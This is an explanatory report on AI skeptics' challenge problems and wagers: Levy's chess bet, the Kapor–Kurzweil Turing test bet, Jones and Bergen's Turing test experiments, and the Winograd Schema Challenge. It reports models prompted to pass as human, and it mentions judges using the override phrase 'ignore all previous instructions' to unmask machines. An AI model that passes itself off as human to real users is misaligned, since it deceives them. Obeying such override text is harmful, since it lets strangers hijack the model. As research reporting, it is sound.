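# Challenge problems and bets set by AI skeptics: what they settled about AI progress

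## What a skeptic's challenge is and how it could settle a dispute

Some critics of artificial intelligence (AI) have put their doubts into a form that others could check. They have named a task that they said machines built in the prevailing way would fail to do, or they have bet money that no machine would do it by a certain date. The practice goes back at least to a chess wager of 1968. Later examples include the Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to; the colored-grid puzzles of the ARC tests; and the ten tasks on which the critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet, with a deadline at the end of 2027.

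In this report, a skeptic is someone who thinks that the dominant approach to AI lacks something general intelligence needs, or that progress will be much slower than AI builders expect. An optimist is anyone who disagrees. A challenge problem is a task published in advance to test whether an AI approach has some ability. A bet attaches stakes to such a task or to another checkable event, such as a rise in unemployment.

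### Why the argument drags on

The dispute now centers on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn by predicting missing words in large collections of text. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) described two camps. One held that the models truly understand language and can reason in a general way, if not yet at a human level. The other held that a program trained on text learns the form of language but not its meaning, because it has no experience of the world that the words describe. A survey that year asked 480 researchers in the field whether a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". About 51% agreed that it could, and 49% disagreed.

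Better models have not ended the dispute over whether AI is intelligent. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does, based on how LLMs behave. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same behavior. He argued that engineers built these systems to predict text, and that this known mechanism explains the output without any appeal to intelligence. To change his mind, he would need evidence that the mechanism alone cannot explain what the system does. It is hard to see how an exam result could provide that, since the mechanism produces every answer, right or wrong.

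Part of the trouble is that "understanding" has no rigorous definition that everyone accepts, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A machine may have understanding by one definition but not by another that requires an internal model of the world. Some people dismiss the question because they don't care how a model produces its output as long as the output is good. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls them "indifferentists".

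Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. They describe the central disagreement as whether existing designs need only more data and computing power, or whether AI needs fundamentally new ideas. After a year in which a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, defended a "responsible" skepticism that accepts rapid progress and doubts only that AI will surpass people at nearly everything, and remake the economy, within a few years. For that kind of skeptic, a test of one skill matters less than a date or an economic figure.

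### The parts of a challenge

Turning a vague claim into a condition that people can check is called operationalization. Suppose a skeptic believes that language models cannot keep track of a changing physical scene. That is the underlying claim, and nobody can test it as it stands. The skeptic has to choose a task and write terms around it, perhaps like these:

| Part | What the parties write down | Invented example |
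|---|---|---|
| Underlying claim | The general statement about AI in dispute | Language models cannot keep track of a changing physical scene |
| Task | What the system must do | Read 200 new short stories and say in which room each lost key ended up |
| Pass mark | The score that counts as success | 90% correct |
| Deadline | The last day on which a pass counts | December 31, 2028 |
| Permitted help | Tools, hints and number of attempts | No internet, no human hints, one attempt per story |
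| Judge | Who decides, and by what rule | A named librarian with a sealed answer key |

Everything below the first row is part of the terms, and gaps in the terms cause disputes later. For example, if the parties don't set the number of attempts the system gets and a model passes on its fortieth, both will be convinced they have won.

A bet needs the same parts, plus stakes and an opponent, and its defenders value it largely because these requirements impose discipline. In *bets beat the market epistemically*, a 2021 post on the blog Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that bets clarify what people are claiming and give them more to lose by being wrong. Caplan conceded that an isolated bet proves nothing and gave more weight to a long record. His "Bettor's Oath", which the forecasting site Metaculus quotes, commits anyone who takes it to bet on a challenged statement, refine it or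 take it back. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, had argued more broadly that academic institutions tend to reward scientists for being popular, and that a market in which they staked their reputations would reward them for being right.

### Winning on the terms

If a model scores 93% on the stories before the deadline, the optimist has won, and the skeptic should pay if there was a bet. But the score doesn't settle whether language models can keep track of a physical scene. If, in 190 of the 200 stories, the key turns up in the last room mentioned, a program that always names that room would score 95% without tracking anything.

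In one benchmark that Mitchell and Krakauer discuss, the system read a short argument and picked which of two statements fitted it. BERT, an early language model, came near human performance. Researchers then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the items to remove those cues, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of random guessing. Anyone who had bet on BERT reaching the original score would have won fairly, but that score was poor evidence that BERT could follow an argument.

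A challenge can also wrongly favor the skeptic. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 21.1% require answers in a special format, which can itself cause a model to fail. A skeptic could therefore win under the terms of a challenge because the model made a formatting error, such as using the wrong kind of brackets, even though its answers were correct.

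A judge can decide who won a challenge or bet by reading its terms. To work out what the result implies for the underlying claim, one has to know how likely that result was under each side's view.

### How far a result should move opinion

Suppose the skeptic gives the model a 5% chance of passing the story test by the deadline, and the optimist gives it 60%. A pass is then 60 ÷ 5 = 12 times as probable on the optimist's view as on the skeptic's, a number called the likelihood ratio. If the model passes, an onlooker multiplies their starting odds on the optimist's view by 12. Someone who thought the two views equally likely ends at 12 to 1 for the optimist, or about 92%. Someone who favored the skeptic 9 to 1 ends at 12 to 9 for the optimist, or about 57%.

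A failure would be weaker evidence. The skeptic gave it a 95% chance and the optimist 40%, a ratio of about 2.4 in the skeptic's favor, which would raise an undecided onlooker's confidence in the skeptic's view only to 70%. Skeptics who call a task nearly impossible therefore stand to lose more from a pass than they could gain from a failure.

If the skeptic had given a pass a 50% chance instead of 5%, the ratio would fall to 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2, and a pass would move the undecided onlooker from 50% to about 55%. The headline would be the same as in the first case, but almost nobody would have learned anything about the underlying claim.

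Much of the disagreement after a result is about these numbers. Suppose a skeptic said 5% beforehand, then explains after a program passes that it could always have done the task by memorizing examples. The skeptic is now, in effect, saying 50%. The explanation may be correct, as it was with BERT, but unless the skeptic wrote down a probability along with the terms, no one can tell a sound objection from a face-saving one. Mitchell and Krakauer considered the more radical possibility that, for models of this size, any test will contain statistical patterns that allow a near-perfect score without humanlike understanding. Anyone who firmly believes this should expect models to pass every test, so no score can be much evidence for or against their view.

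The arithmetic describes how people should change their beliefs, but in practice they do so less neatly. In an adversarial collaboration, scholars who disagree design and run a study together, which is about as close as academia comes to a fair challenge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of participants on whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

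### What betting odds reveal

Skeptics seldom publish a probability, but the odds they offer can stand in for one. *Betting odds* (2015) sets out that at odds of x to y, a bettor who stakes n dollars either wins x/y times n or loses the stake. If the skeptic offers 10 to 1 against a pass, an optimist who stakes $100 wins $1,000 or loses $100. If p is the chance of a pass, the optimist breaks even when 1,000p = 100(1 − p), which gives p = 1/11, or about 9%. The offer makes sense for the skeptic only if they think the chance of a pass is lower than that, and for the optimist only if they think it is higher. In general, the break-even probability is y/(x + y).

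The odds someone accepts put a limit on what they believe. The economist Brad DeLong once gave his colleague Noah Smith 50-to-1 odds that inflation would go over 5%. Smith's break-even point was 1/51, or about 2%, so he could take the bet without expecting inflation that high. At even odds the break-even point is 50%, so two people who believed 51% and 49% could take opposite sides.

All this assumes that people bet for the money at stake, but they often have other reasons. Smith argued, in a passage excerpted in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, that a bet may offset another risk. For example, an engineer with a fortune in AI shares might sensibly bet against AI progress as insurance. Caplan replied in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that few people manage their finances so coherently. He argued that they think about one question at a time, and that pressing them to bet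 on that question is the best way to find out what they believe. Caplan is probably right about most small private bets. He is less persuasive when he treats a refusal to bet as an admission of ignorance, because people may decline for reasons other than fear of losing, as another writer at Econlib objects.

Publicity and charity weaken the signal further. A person who gives a claim a 20% chance and bets $200 on it at even odds loses $120 on average, which is cheap advertising for a book. Losing also hurts less if the stake goes to a good cause. Long Bets, a public wager registry run by the Long Now Foundation, requires even odds and sends all winnings to charity. It also ties up the money. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* calculated that, assuming a 3% return inside the scheme and 7% outside, a ten-year bet is worth making for the charity's sake only if the chance of winning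 exceeds 73%. Yet when the same author counted the site's expired predictions in 2017, false ones outnumbered true ones by more than three to one. The programmer who wrote the site's original software was unsurprised by the poor returns, commenting in *Long Bets by Confidence Level* that nobody makes a Long Bet to get a charity more money eventually.

### The vocabulary of testing

Most modern challenges are benchmarks, fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school word problems where an answer counts as correct only if it matches the key exactly.

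Developers train models on much of the public internet, so a published test may end up in the training data. This problem is called contamination. A model trained on the 200 stories and their answer key can score 100% from memory. The usual defense is a hidden test set, which the organizers keep from developers. In the librarian's case, this means locking the stories in a drawer until the day of the test.

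The harness is the software around a model during a test. It controls what information the model receives and retains, and what tools it may use. A model might fail a long maze when the harness shows it only the current screen, but solve it when the harness keeps a log of earlier moves. Two people can therefore accurately report different scores for the same model, so the terms should specify the harness as part of the permitted help.

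A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. According to Sarma and colleagues, the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, was about 44% in 2020, and by 2024 several models scored over 86%, compared with about 90% for human experts. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical noise in their scores, and judged 29 of 60 benchmarks saturated. Saturation was more common among older benchmarks. Hidden test sets made little difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had one, so the evidence for this is weak. The paper also distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the top models have similar scores well below the maximum. A new method can end stagnation, though skeptics sometimes interpret it as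 a permanent limit.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The story test has very little of it if naming the last room is enough to score 95%. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things they could not observe directly, such as personality. AI researchers have been slow to adopt it. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Of the articles that defined the ability being tested, nearly half used a contested definition. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) goes further, stating that few benchmarks, if any, have been properly validated.

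### Should skeptics write the tests?

There is a good case for letting skeptics set the tests. They have thought hardest about what the machines lack, and if they are right, a test of that missing ability should stay difficult even as models improve at everything else. If a model does pass, skeptics can hardly call the test too easy without admitting to a mistake, whereas they could say that about a test written by the company that built the model.

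The case against such challenges begins with how people choose hard tasks. The simplest method is to try tasks on current models and keep the ones they fail. This produces a list of today's weaknesses, each of which may reflect a missing ingredient of intelligence or just something developers have not yet fixed. Publishing the list gives developers a reason to fix those weaknesses. Sarma and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Expertise in what machines lack also does not make someone good at spotting shortcuts, because people doing the same task typically cannot see the patterns that models exploit. A skeptic can write the story test in good faith without noticing a pattern in where the keys end up.

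## Two early wagers: David Levy on chess and Mitchell Kapor on the Turing test

The best-known early test of an AI skeptic was a chess game that involved no bet. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that this looked far off, because a ten-year-old beginner had beaten one of the leading programs. Dreyfus argued that good players sense which part of the board matters and calculate only there, instead of going through the possible moves one by one. He thought that a program built to go through moves had no way to sense where to look.

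In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a program Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT. AI researchers were delighted. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of the day and had never ruled out better ones. Since nobody had written down any terms, both sides could keep thinking they were right. Dreyfus was also a weak player, so his loss was poor evidence about whether a program could beat a strong one by counting out possible moves.

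### Levy's bet

In August 1968, at an AI conference in Edinburgh, the 23-year-old Scottish chess champion David Levy beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of AI, in a friendly game. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) recounts that McCarthy then said a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy, who was earning £895 a year, offered to bet £500 (then $1,250) that he was wrong. Their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side. Two more computer scientists, Seymour Papert and Edward Kozdrowicki, joined later, and the total rose to £1,250.

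Levy would win the bet if no program beat him in a tournament match within ten years. In 1969 he became an International Master, a title one step below grandmaster, so a program had to beat a good professional rather than the best human player.

For most of the decade, Levy had little to worry about. But when a program called Chess 4.5 began doing well in human events in 1977, he decided it was time "to defend the human race against the coming invasion", as quoted in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. He won short matches against Chess 4.5, the Soviet program Kaissa and Mac Hack. In August and September 1978, he played his last opponent, Chess 4.7, which ran on a mainframe, in Toronto.

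Programs of this kind looked a limited number of moves ahead, scored the positions they reached and played toward the best one. They seldom missed a short combination, but they could not detect a threat fifteen moves away. Levy therefore tried to avoid positions that rewarded calculation. The game records in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* show that he opened both of his wins as White by moving a pawn to c4 and then another to a3, a move that threatens nothing. In one of those games the players had exchanged queens by move 20, and Levy won by advancing a pawn until the program could no longer stop it.

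Levy also opened quietly in the first game, but the program sacrificed a knight on move 12 and got a winning position before he escaped with a draw in the endgame. In the fourth game he dropped this approach and played the Latvian Gambit, a risky opening that leads to the kind of tactical fight computers are good at. He lost, and it was the first time a computer had beaten a human master in tournament play. He went back to c4 and a3 in the fifth game and won, giving him a 3½ to 1½ lead that made a sixth game unnecessary.

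Three of the four losers paid promptly. The fourth, Kozdrowicki, had not paid by February 1979 despite several calls and letters, according to a letter from Levy reprinted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*.

Levy won a second, five-year bet by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. He also put up $1,000 toward a prize for the first program to defeat him, and the magazine *Omni* added $4,000. In 1989 Deep Thought, a machine first developed at Carnegie Mellon University, won the prize by beating him 4–0.

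### A date, not a limit

McCarthy's forecast was about eleven years too early. Levy's win in 1978 was good evidence against the expectation of rapid progress, but almost no evidence that programs would never beat a master. Someone who thought no program would ever do so would have given Levy a 100% chance of winning the bet, and someone who expected it to happen around 1990 would have given him perhaps 95%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.05, so an onlooker undecided between those two views should have stayed undecided.

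The games were more informative than the result because Levy needed a careful strategy against one program's weakness and nearly lost even with it. He drew the right lesson at the time, writing that his opponent was far stronger than he had thought possible in 1968.

Levy's longer-range forecasts were mixed. In 1973 he wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, and he was right, with a little over a year to spare. But he also speculated that no program would become an International Master before the end of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. In 1996 he told *Popular Science* that he would stake his life on Garry Kasparov beating Deep Blue, Deep Thought's successor, and that Kasparov could win 6–0 if he wanted to. Kasparov won 4–2, then lost the rematch in 1997.

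Levy's side bets show even more clearly that a skeptic's prediction can hold at first and fail a few years later. In 1974 he bet the programmers of CHAOS $100 that they could not make a computer play the ending of rook and pawn against rook perfectly within a year. They paid, admitting that they had not even managed to start. In 1977 he made a similar bet with the Soviet programmer Vladimir Arlazarov, staking a case of Scotch against a case of vodka, and lost about a year later.

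Ken Thompson, a computer scientist, heard Levy say in 1974 that computers would never play this ending. He went to his hotel room and worked out that a machine could store the right move for every possible position in it. Levy objected that the ending required looking too many moves ahead, and Thompson replied that his method did not depend on looking ahead. Levy's objection was sound for the chess programs of the time, but he had wrongly applied it to computers in general.

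Dreyfus's argument has a similar weakness, because chess turned out not to require the human intuition he thought machines lacked. Deep Thought and its successors made up for whatever intuition they lacked by searching vastly more positions than earlier programs. He may well still have been right about how people play.

### The Turing test and the bet on it

Chess was an easy subject for a bet because everyone agreed on the rules, whereas the Turing test is much less well defined. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a practical substitute for the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human, and the machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell them apart. Turing left open how long the conversation should last and how expert the judges should be.

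In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, bet the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. It was the first wager on Long Bets (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor is right and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he is wrong.

Kapor explained his reasons in an essay, *Why I Think I Will Win* (Kapor, 2002). He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because those rely on recalling facts. He thought conversation was different because people constantly talk about their bodies, senses and feelings. Kurzweil expected machines to get much of their knowledge from scanned books, but Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience and never write most of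 it down. He therefore expected that a smart judge could identify even a machine that had read a whole library by asking it about being human.

Kurzweil expected researchers to reverse-engineer the brain and build programs that worked the same way. He also thought research was accelerating, so that 27 years would bring far more progress than people assumed. Kapor replied that nobody knew whether information processing was all there was to the mind, and that comparing the brain to a computer might one day look as dated as comparing it to a telephone switchboard.

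### The rules in full

Kurzweil and Kapor set their own detailed rules, which Kurzweil (2002) lays out in *A wager on the Turing test*. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil or his delegate has one seat, Kapor or his delegate has another, and those two choose the third member. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses someone to represent a middle position.

The committee appoints three judges and three "human foils", the people the computer competes against. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation. Nobody with a brain implant or other machine enhancement can serve. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours apiece, so a trial takes 24 hours of conversation. The candidates may invent life stories.

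Each judge then labels every candidate human or machine, and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer must clear two thresholds:

- It must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- Its median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

Here is an invented trial in which the first two judges label the computer human but it still fails:

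| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Foil B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil C | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The computer has fooled two judges, but its median matches only Foil B's, and it needed to match or beat two foils.

The second threshold is demanding even for a perfect imitator. Judges who could not tell which candidate was the computer would rank all four at random, and without ties the computer would finish in the top two half the time. Ties count in its favor and raise its chance to about 56%. That is also its chance of passing the trial if each judge labels only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, because a computer that clears the second threshold then always clears the first.

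The rules require at least three trials in a session but do not specify how many the computer must pass. With three trials, a perfect imitator would have about a 92% chance if it needed to pass one, 59% if it needed two, and 18% if it needed all three. The rules also do not specify whether the judges should be AI experts or members of the public. The committee would have to decide both points, and Kapor's and Kurzweil's representatives would have good reason to disagree.

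### Announced passes

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which made its odd English and patchy knowledge easier to excuse. The Daily Dot reported that the conversations lasted five minutes and that the program fooled 33% of the judges, above the pass mark of 30%. The Daily Dot also asked whether Kapor now owed Kurzweil $20,000.

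The 30% mark comes from a forecast by Turing. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that he expected the average judge, by about 2000, to have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The organizers used the figure from this forecast as their definition of success.

Kurzweil had the most to gain from accepting the result, but he rejected it, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). He posted a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by the computer scientist Hector Levesque and colleagues, had already proposed Winograd schemas as a replacement for the Turing test.

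Two cognitive scientists, Jones and Bergen, made a far more serious attempt. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), they had each judge chat with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then choose the human. If judges could not tell the two apart, they would choose the machine half the time. The final paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), covers 1,023 of these games, played by 126 students and 158 people recruited online.

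Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games when it was prompted to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Meta's Llama 3.1 won 56% with the same persona. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 36% and Llama 3.1 won 38%. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges were paying attention. It won 23%.

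Because the five-minute games were short, typically with only eight messages, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games that lasted fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they tested GPT-5, which won 59%. Llama again won 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. The extra time helped people catch ELIZA but not the language models.

| Test | Length of conversation | Judges | Pass mark | Result |
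|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Reading, 2014 | 5 minutes | Competition judges | Fool 30% | Goostman fooled 33% |
| Jones and Bergen, short games | Up to 5 minutes, shared by two chats | Students and online recruits | Judges do no better than chance | GPT-4.5 won 73% |
| Jones and Bergen, long games | 15 minutes, shared by two chats | Online recruits | Judges do no better than chance | GPT-5 won 59% |
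| Kapor–Kurzweil bet | 2 hours per candidate | Three, chosen by the committee | Fool two judges and match two foils in rank | No session reported |

These experiments do not meet the terms of the bet, but they do test Kapor's reasoning. He thought that questions about human experience would expose a machine, yet in the short games such questions were among the least effective that judges asked. Jones and Bergen suggest an explanation: the models' training text is full of descriptions of experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. People may leave a great deal unsaid, as Kapor argued, but they have written down enough for a machine to pass as human for fifteen minutes. Kurzweil was more accurate about learning from text than about copying the brain, since language models learned to converse without anyone reverse-engineering a brain.

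Kapor can still reasonably hope that a determined judge with two hours would get a different result. The judges who did best typed nonsense or used tricks such as telling the machine to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges tried these methods, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether the methods worked or whether the people who used them were better at the game. They left for future work tests that last an hour or more and tests with expert judges. An expert with two hours for each candidate could try every trick many times.

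A pass under the bet's rules would also not settle what the test measures. Only 12% of the short games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges relied more often on writing style and the flow of the conversation, and not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen think the test may now measure how humanlike a machine seems more than how intelligent it is. If so, a model can fail by showing too much knowledge.

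As of early December 2026, the bet is still open, with no report of a session under its rules. In September, the Hungarian news site ma.hu reported that Kurzweil was standing by his decades-old forecast for around 2029 (*2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*). A year earlier, the 524 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave a machine an 85% chance of passing under the bet's rules in time. Kurzweil can call a session before the final one in 2029 if he supplies the computer and raises the money to run the test.

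## The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque thought the Turing test rewarded deception and was hard to judge fairly. In 2011 he proposed testing machines on pronouns instead. His best-known example is a pair of sentences:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" means the suitcase. Readers work this out easily, apparently because they know how objects fit into containers. Hector Levesque named such pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 work on language understanding contains a similar pair about councilmen and demonstrators. Each question has one right answer, so a program can't avoid it by posing as a teenager with poor English,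 as the chatbot Eugene Goostman did in Turing test competitions.

### The rules and the claim behind them

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues explain how the rules were supposed to block shortcuts. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random. A program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun will be right about one sentence in each pair and wrong about the other, so it scores 50% on average. So does a program that uses any other shortcut that doesn't depend on the word that differs between the two sentences.

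Two more rules exclude sentences in which that word itself gives away the answer. One excludes pairs such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant/carcinogenic", since pills cannot be pregnant. The other excludes a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because it was going "so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. Levesque and his co-authors called a schema "Google-proof" if it could not be solved using such word statistics. The sentences also had to be so easy for people that a reader might not notice the ambiguity.

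These rules made schemas hard to write. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who wrote most of the published collection, managed about three an hour. For example, he and his colleagues abandoned "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish/worthless" because "foolish mistake" is a stock phrase.

The challenge was based on the claim that a machine would need commonsense knowledge, and the ability to reason with it, to do well. Before the first contest, *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz) predicted that a winning system "should be capable of supporting a wide range of commonsense reasoning", with uses in planning, diagnosis and understanding stories. Levesque, Davis and Leora Morgenstern had written in 2012 that access to a large body of English text "would likely not help much", provided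 the answers were not already online (quoted in Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, *Back to Square One*, 2021).

### The 2016 contest

The speech-software company Nuance Communications offered $25,000 to the first program to reach human level. The organizers planned two rounds of 60 questions and saved the schemas for the second because they took so long to write. The first round used lightly edited passages from existing books, each with a pronoun to resolve but no twin sentence. One question came from a children's story: "The donkey wished a wart on its hind leg would disappear, and it did." The program had to work out that "it" meant the wart.

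A program needed 90% to reach the second round, and the best first-round scores above 65% could win prizes of $500 to $1,000, according to the contest website, Commonsense Reasoning. The organizers gave two different thresholds for the main prize. Their plan required 90% or a score within three points of human agreement, whichever was higher. Their later report, *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz), gives 90% in both rounds and a score within five points of human performance. No program came close to either threshold.

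To check that people found the questions easy, the organizers tested a larger pool on 21 volunteers, two-thirds of whom were not native English speakers. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that 91% of the answers matched the intended ones. The figure was 96.75% on the 60 questions chosen for the first round, but the organizers had picked those partly because the volunteers agreed on them. Random guessing would have scored 44% on the pool the first round drew on, since some pronouns had three or more possible referents.

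Four teams entered six programs in New York in July 2016:

| Entrant | Correct out of 60 | Score as run | Score with corrected files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick Dhondt, independent | 27 | 45% | – |
| Denis Robert, independent | 19 | 32% | – |
| Nicos Isaak, Open University of Cyprus | 29 | 48% | – |
| Quan Liu, University of Science and Technology of China, program 1 | 28 | 47% | 48% |
| Quan Liu, program 2 | 29 | 48% | 58% |
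| Quan Liu, program 3 | 27 | 45% | 58% |

Unexpected punctuation in the question files had interfered with Liu's programs, and the last column gives their scores after the organizers fixed it. Even then no entrant came near 90%, so the second round, which would have used Winograd schemas, never took place. No other Winograd Schema Challenge contest has been held.

The contest may also have drawn a weaker field than it could have. Artificial Detective's *winograd schema challenge 2016 results* (2019), a blog post, complains that the organizers announced the first-round format too late and that several would-be entrants pulled out. According to Kocijan and colleagues, most programs other than Liu's contained only the knowledge needed for the published examples, which was useless on new ones. The organizers offered the contest again in 2018, but it never ran a second time, and Nuance withdrew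 the prize.

### From chance to 90%

Researchers kept working on the published schemas, usually on a standard set of 273 sentences. Progress was slow until they began using language models:

| Year | System | Accuracy on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Neural network with added commonsense knowledge | 52.8% |
| 2018 | Program that looks for evidence with a search engine | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Group of 14 language models | 63.7% |
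| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned on similar puzzles | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on similar puzzles | 83.1% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, without fine-tuning | 88.3% |
| – | People, in two studies | 92.1% and 96.5% |

The scores in the first rows are weak evidence that the programs did better than guessing. With only 273 sentences, a program that guesses has a 4% chance of scoring above 55%, and if ten such programs try, there is more than a one in three chance that at least one will. The scores in the later rows are far too high to be explained by luck.

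An older reasoning program by the researcher Arpit Sharma is an example of the work the organizers had hoped to encourage. It solved 84.2% of a slightly larger set when a person prepared the sentences and supplied the background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when software prepared the sentences. The program could reason well enough, but no one had an automatic way to give it the input it needed.

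Language models avoided that problem. *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (2018) turned each schema into a question about which of two sentences is more probable. For "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the method replaces "it" with each noun in turn, so one sentence ends "because the trophy is too big" and the other ends "because the suitcase is too big". The model estimates the probability of each word given the words before it, and multiplying these estimates gives the probability of the whole sentence. The program picks the noun from the more probable sentence.

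The two sentences differ only from the inserted noun onward. Here are some invented numbers, assuming for simplicity that "is too" is equally probable in both:

| | With "trophy" | With "suitcase" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the noun after "because the" | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of "big" at the end | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.006 | 0.004 |

The program answers "trophy". If the last word is "small" and its probabilities are 0.1 with "trophy" and 0.3 with "suitcase", the products become 0.002 and 0.012, and the answer changes to "suitcase". The method can go wrong when one noun is much more common than the other. If "suitcase" had a probability of 0.08, its product for "big" would be 0.008, and the program would wrongly choose it. A variant therefore ignores the noun's probability and compares only the probabilities of the words that follow. For a large version of GPT-2, this raised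 accuracy from 64% to 69%.

Whatever the program knows about containers comes only from predicting words in large amounts of text, a resource that Levesque and his co-authors had expected to be of little use.

### What fine-tuning added

The next gains came from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining and Sentence Structure Modelling for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019) found that fine-tuning raised BERT's score by 10 to 20 points, from little better than chance. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019) raised the record by 8.8 points by fine-tuning on similar puzzles, many of them written by students.

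A much larger training set, *WinoGrande*, soon followed. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that models were relying on accidental patterns in the schemas. To build a harder test, they paid online workers to write 77,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences in pairs, had three other workers check each one, and kept the roughly 53,000 that passed.

The team then filtered out sentences that were too easy for a machine. They used 6,000 of them to fine-tune RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and then used it to convert each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers. In each round, they trained 64 simple classifiers, each on a random sample of 10,000 sentences, and used them to predict the answers to the rest from those numbers alone. If at least three-quarters of the predictions for a sentence were right, the team marked it for removal. They removed up to 500 marked sentences per round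 and stopped when they marked fewer than 500 in a round.

The filter caught patterns people had missed. One sentence described a monkey that loved balls and ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". A program can link "exciting" to the balls because "loved" is also a positive word, without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. Only 12,282 sentences remained after filtering. People scored 94% on the final test, and RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on nearly 41,000 sentences, including those the filter had rejected.

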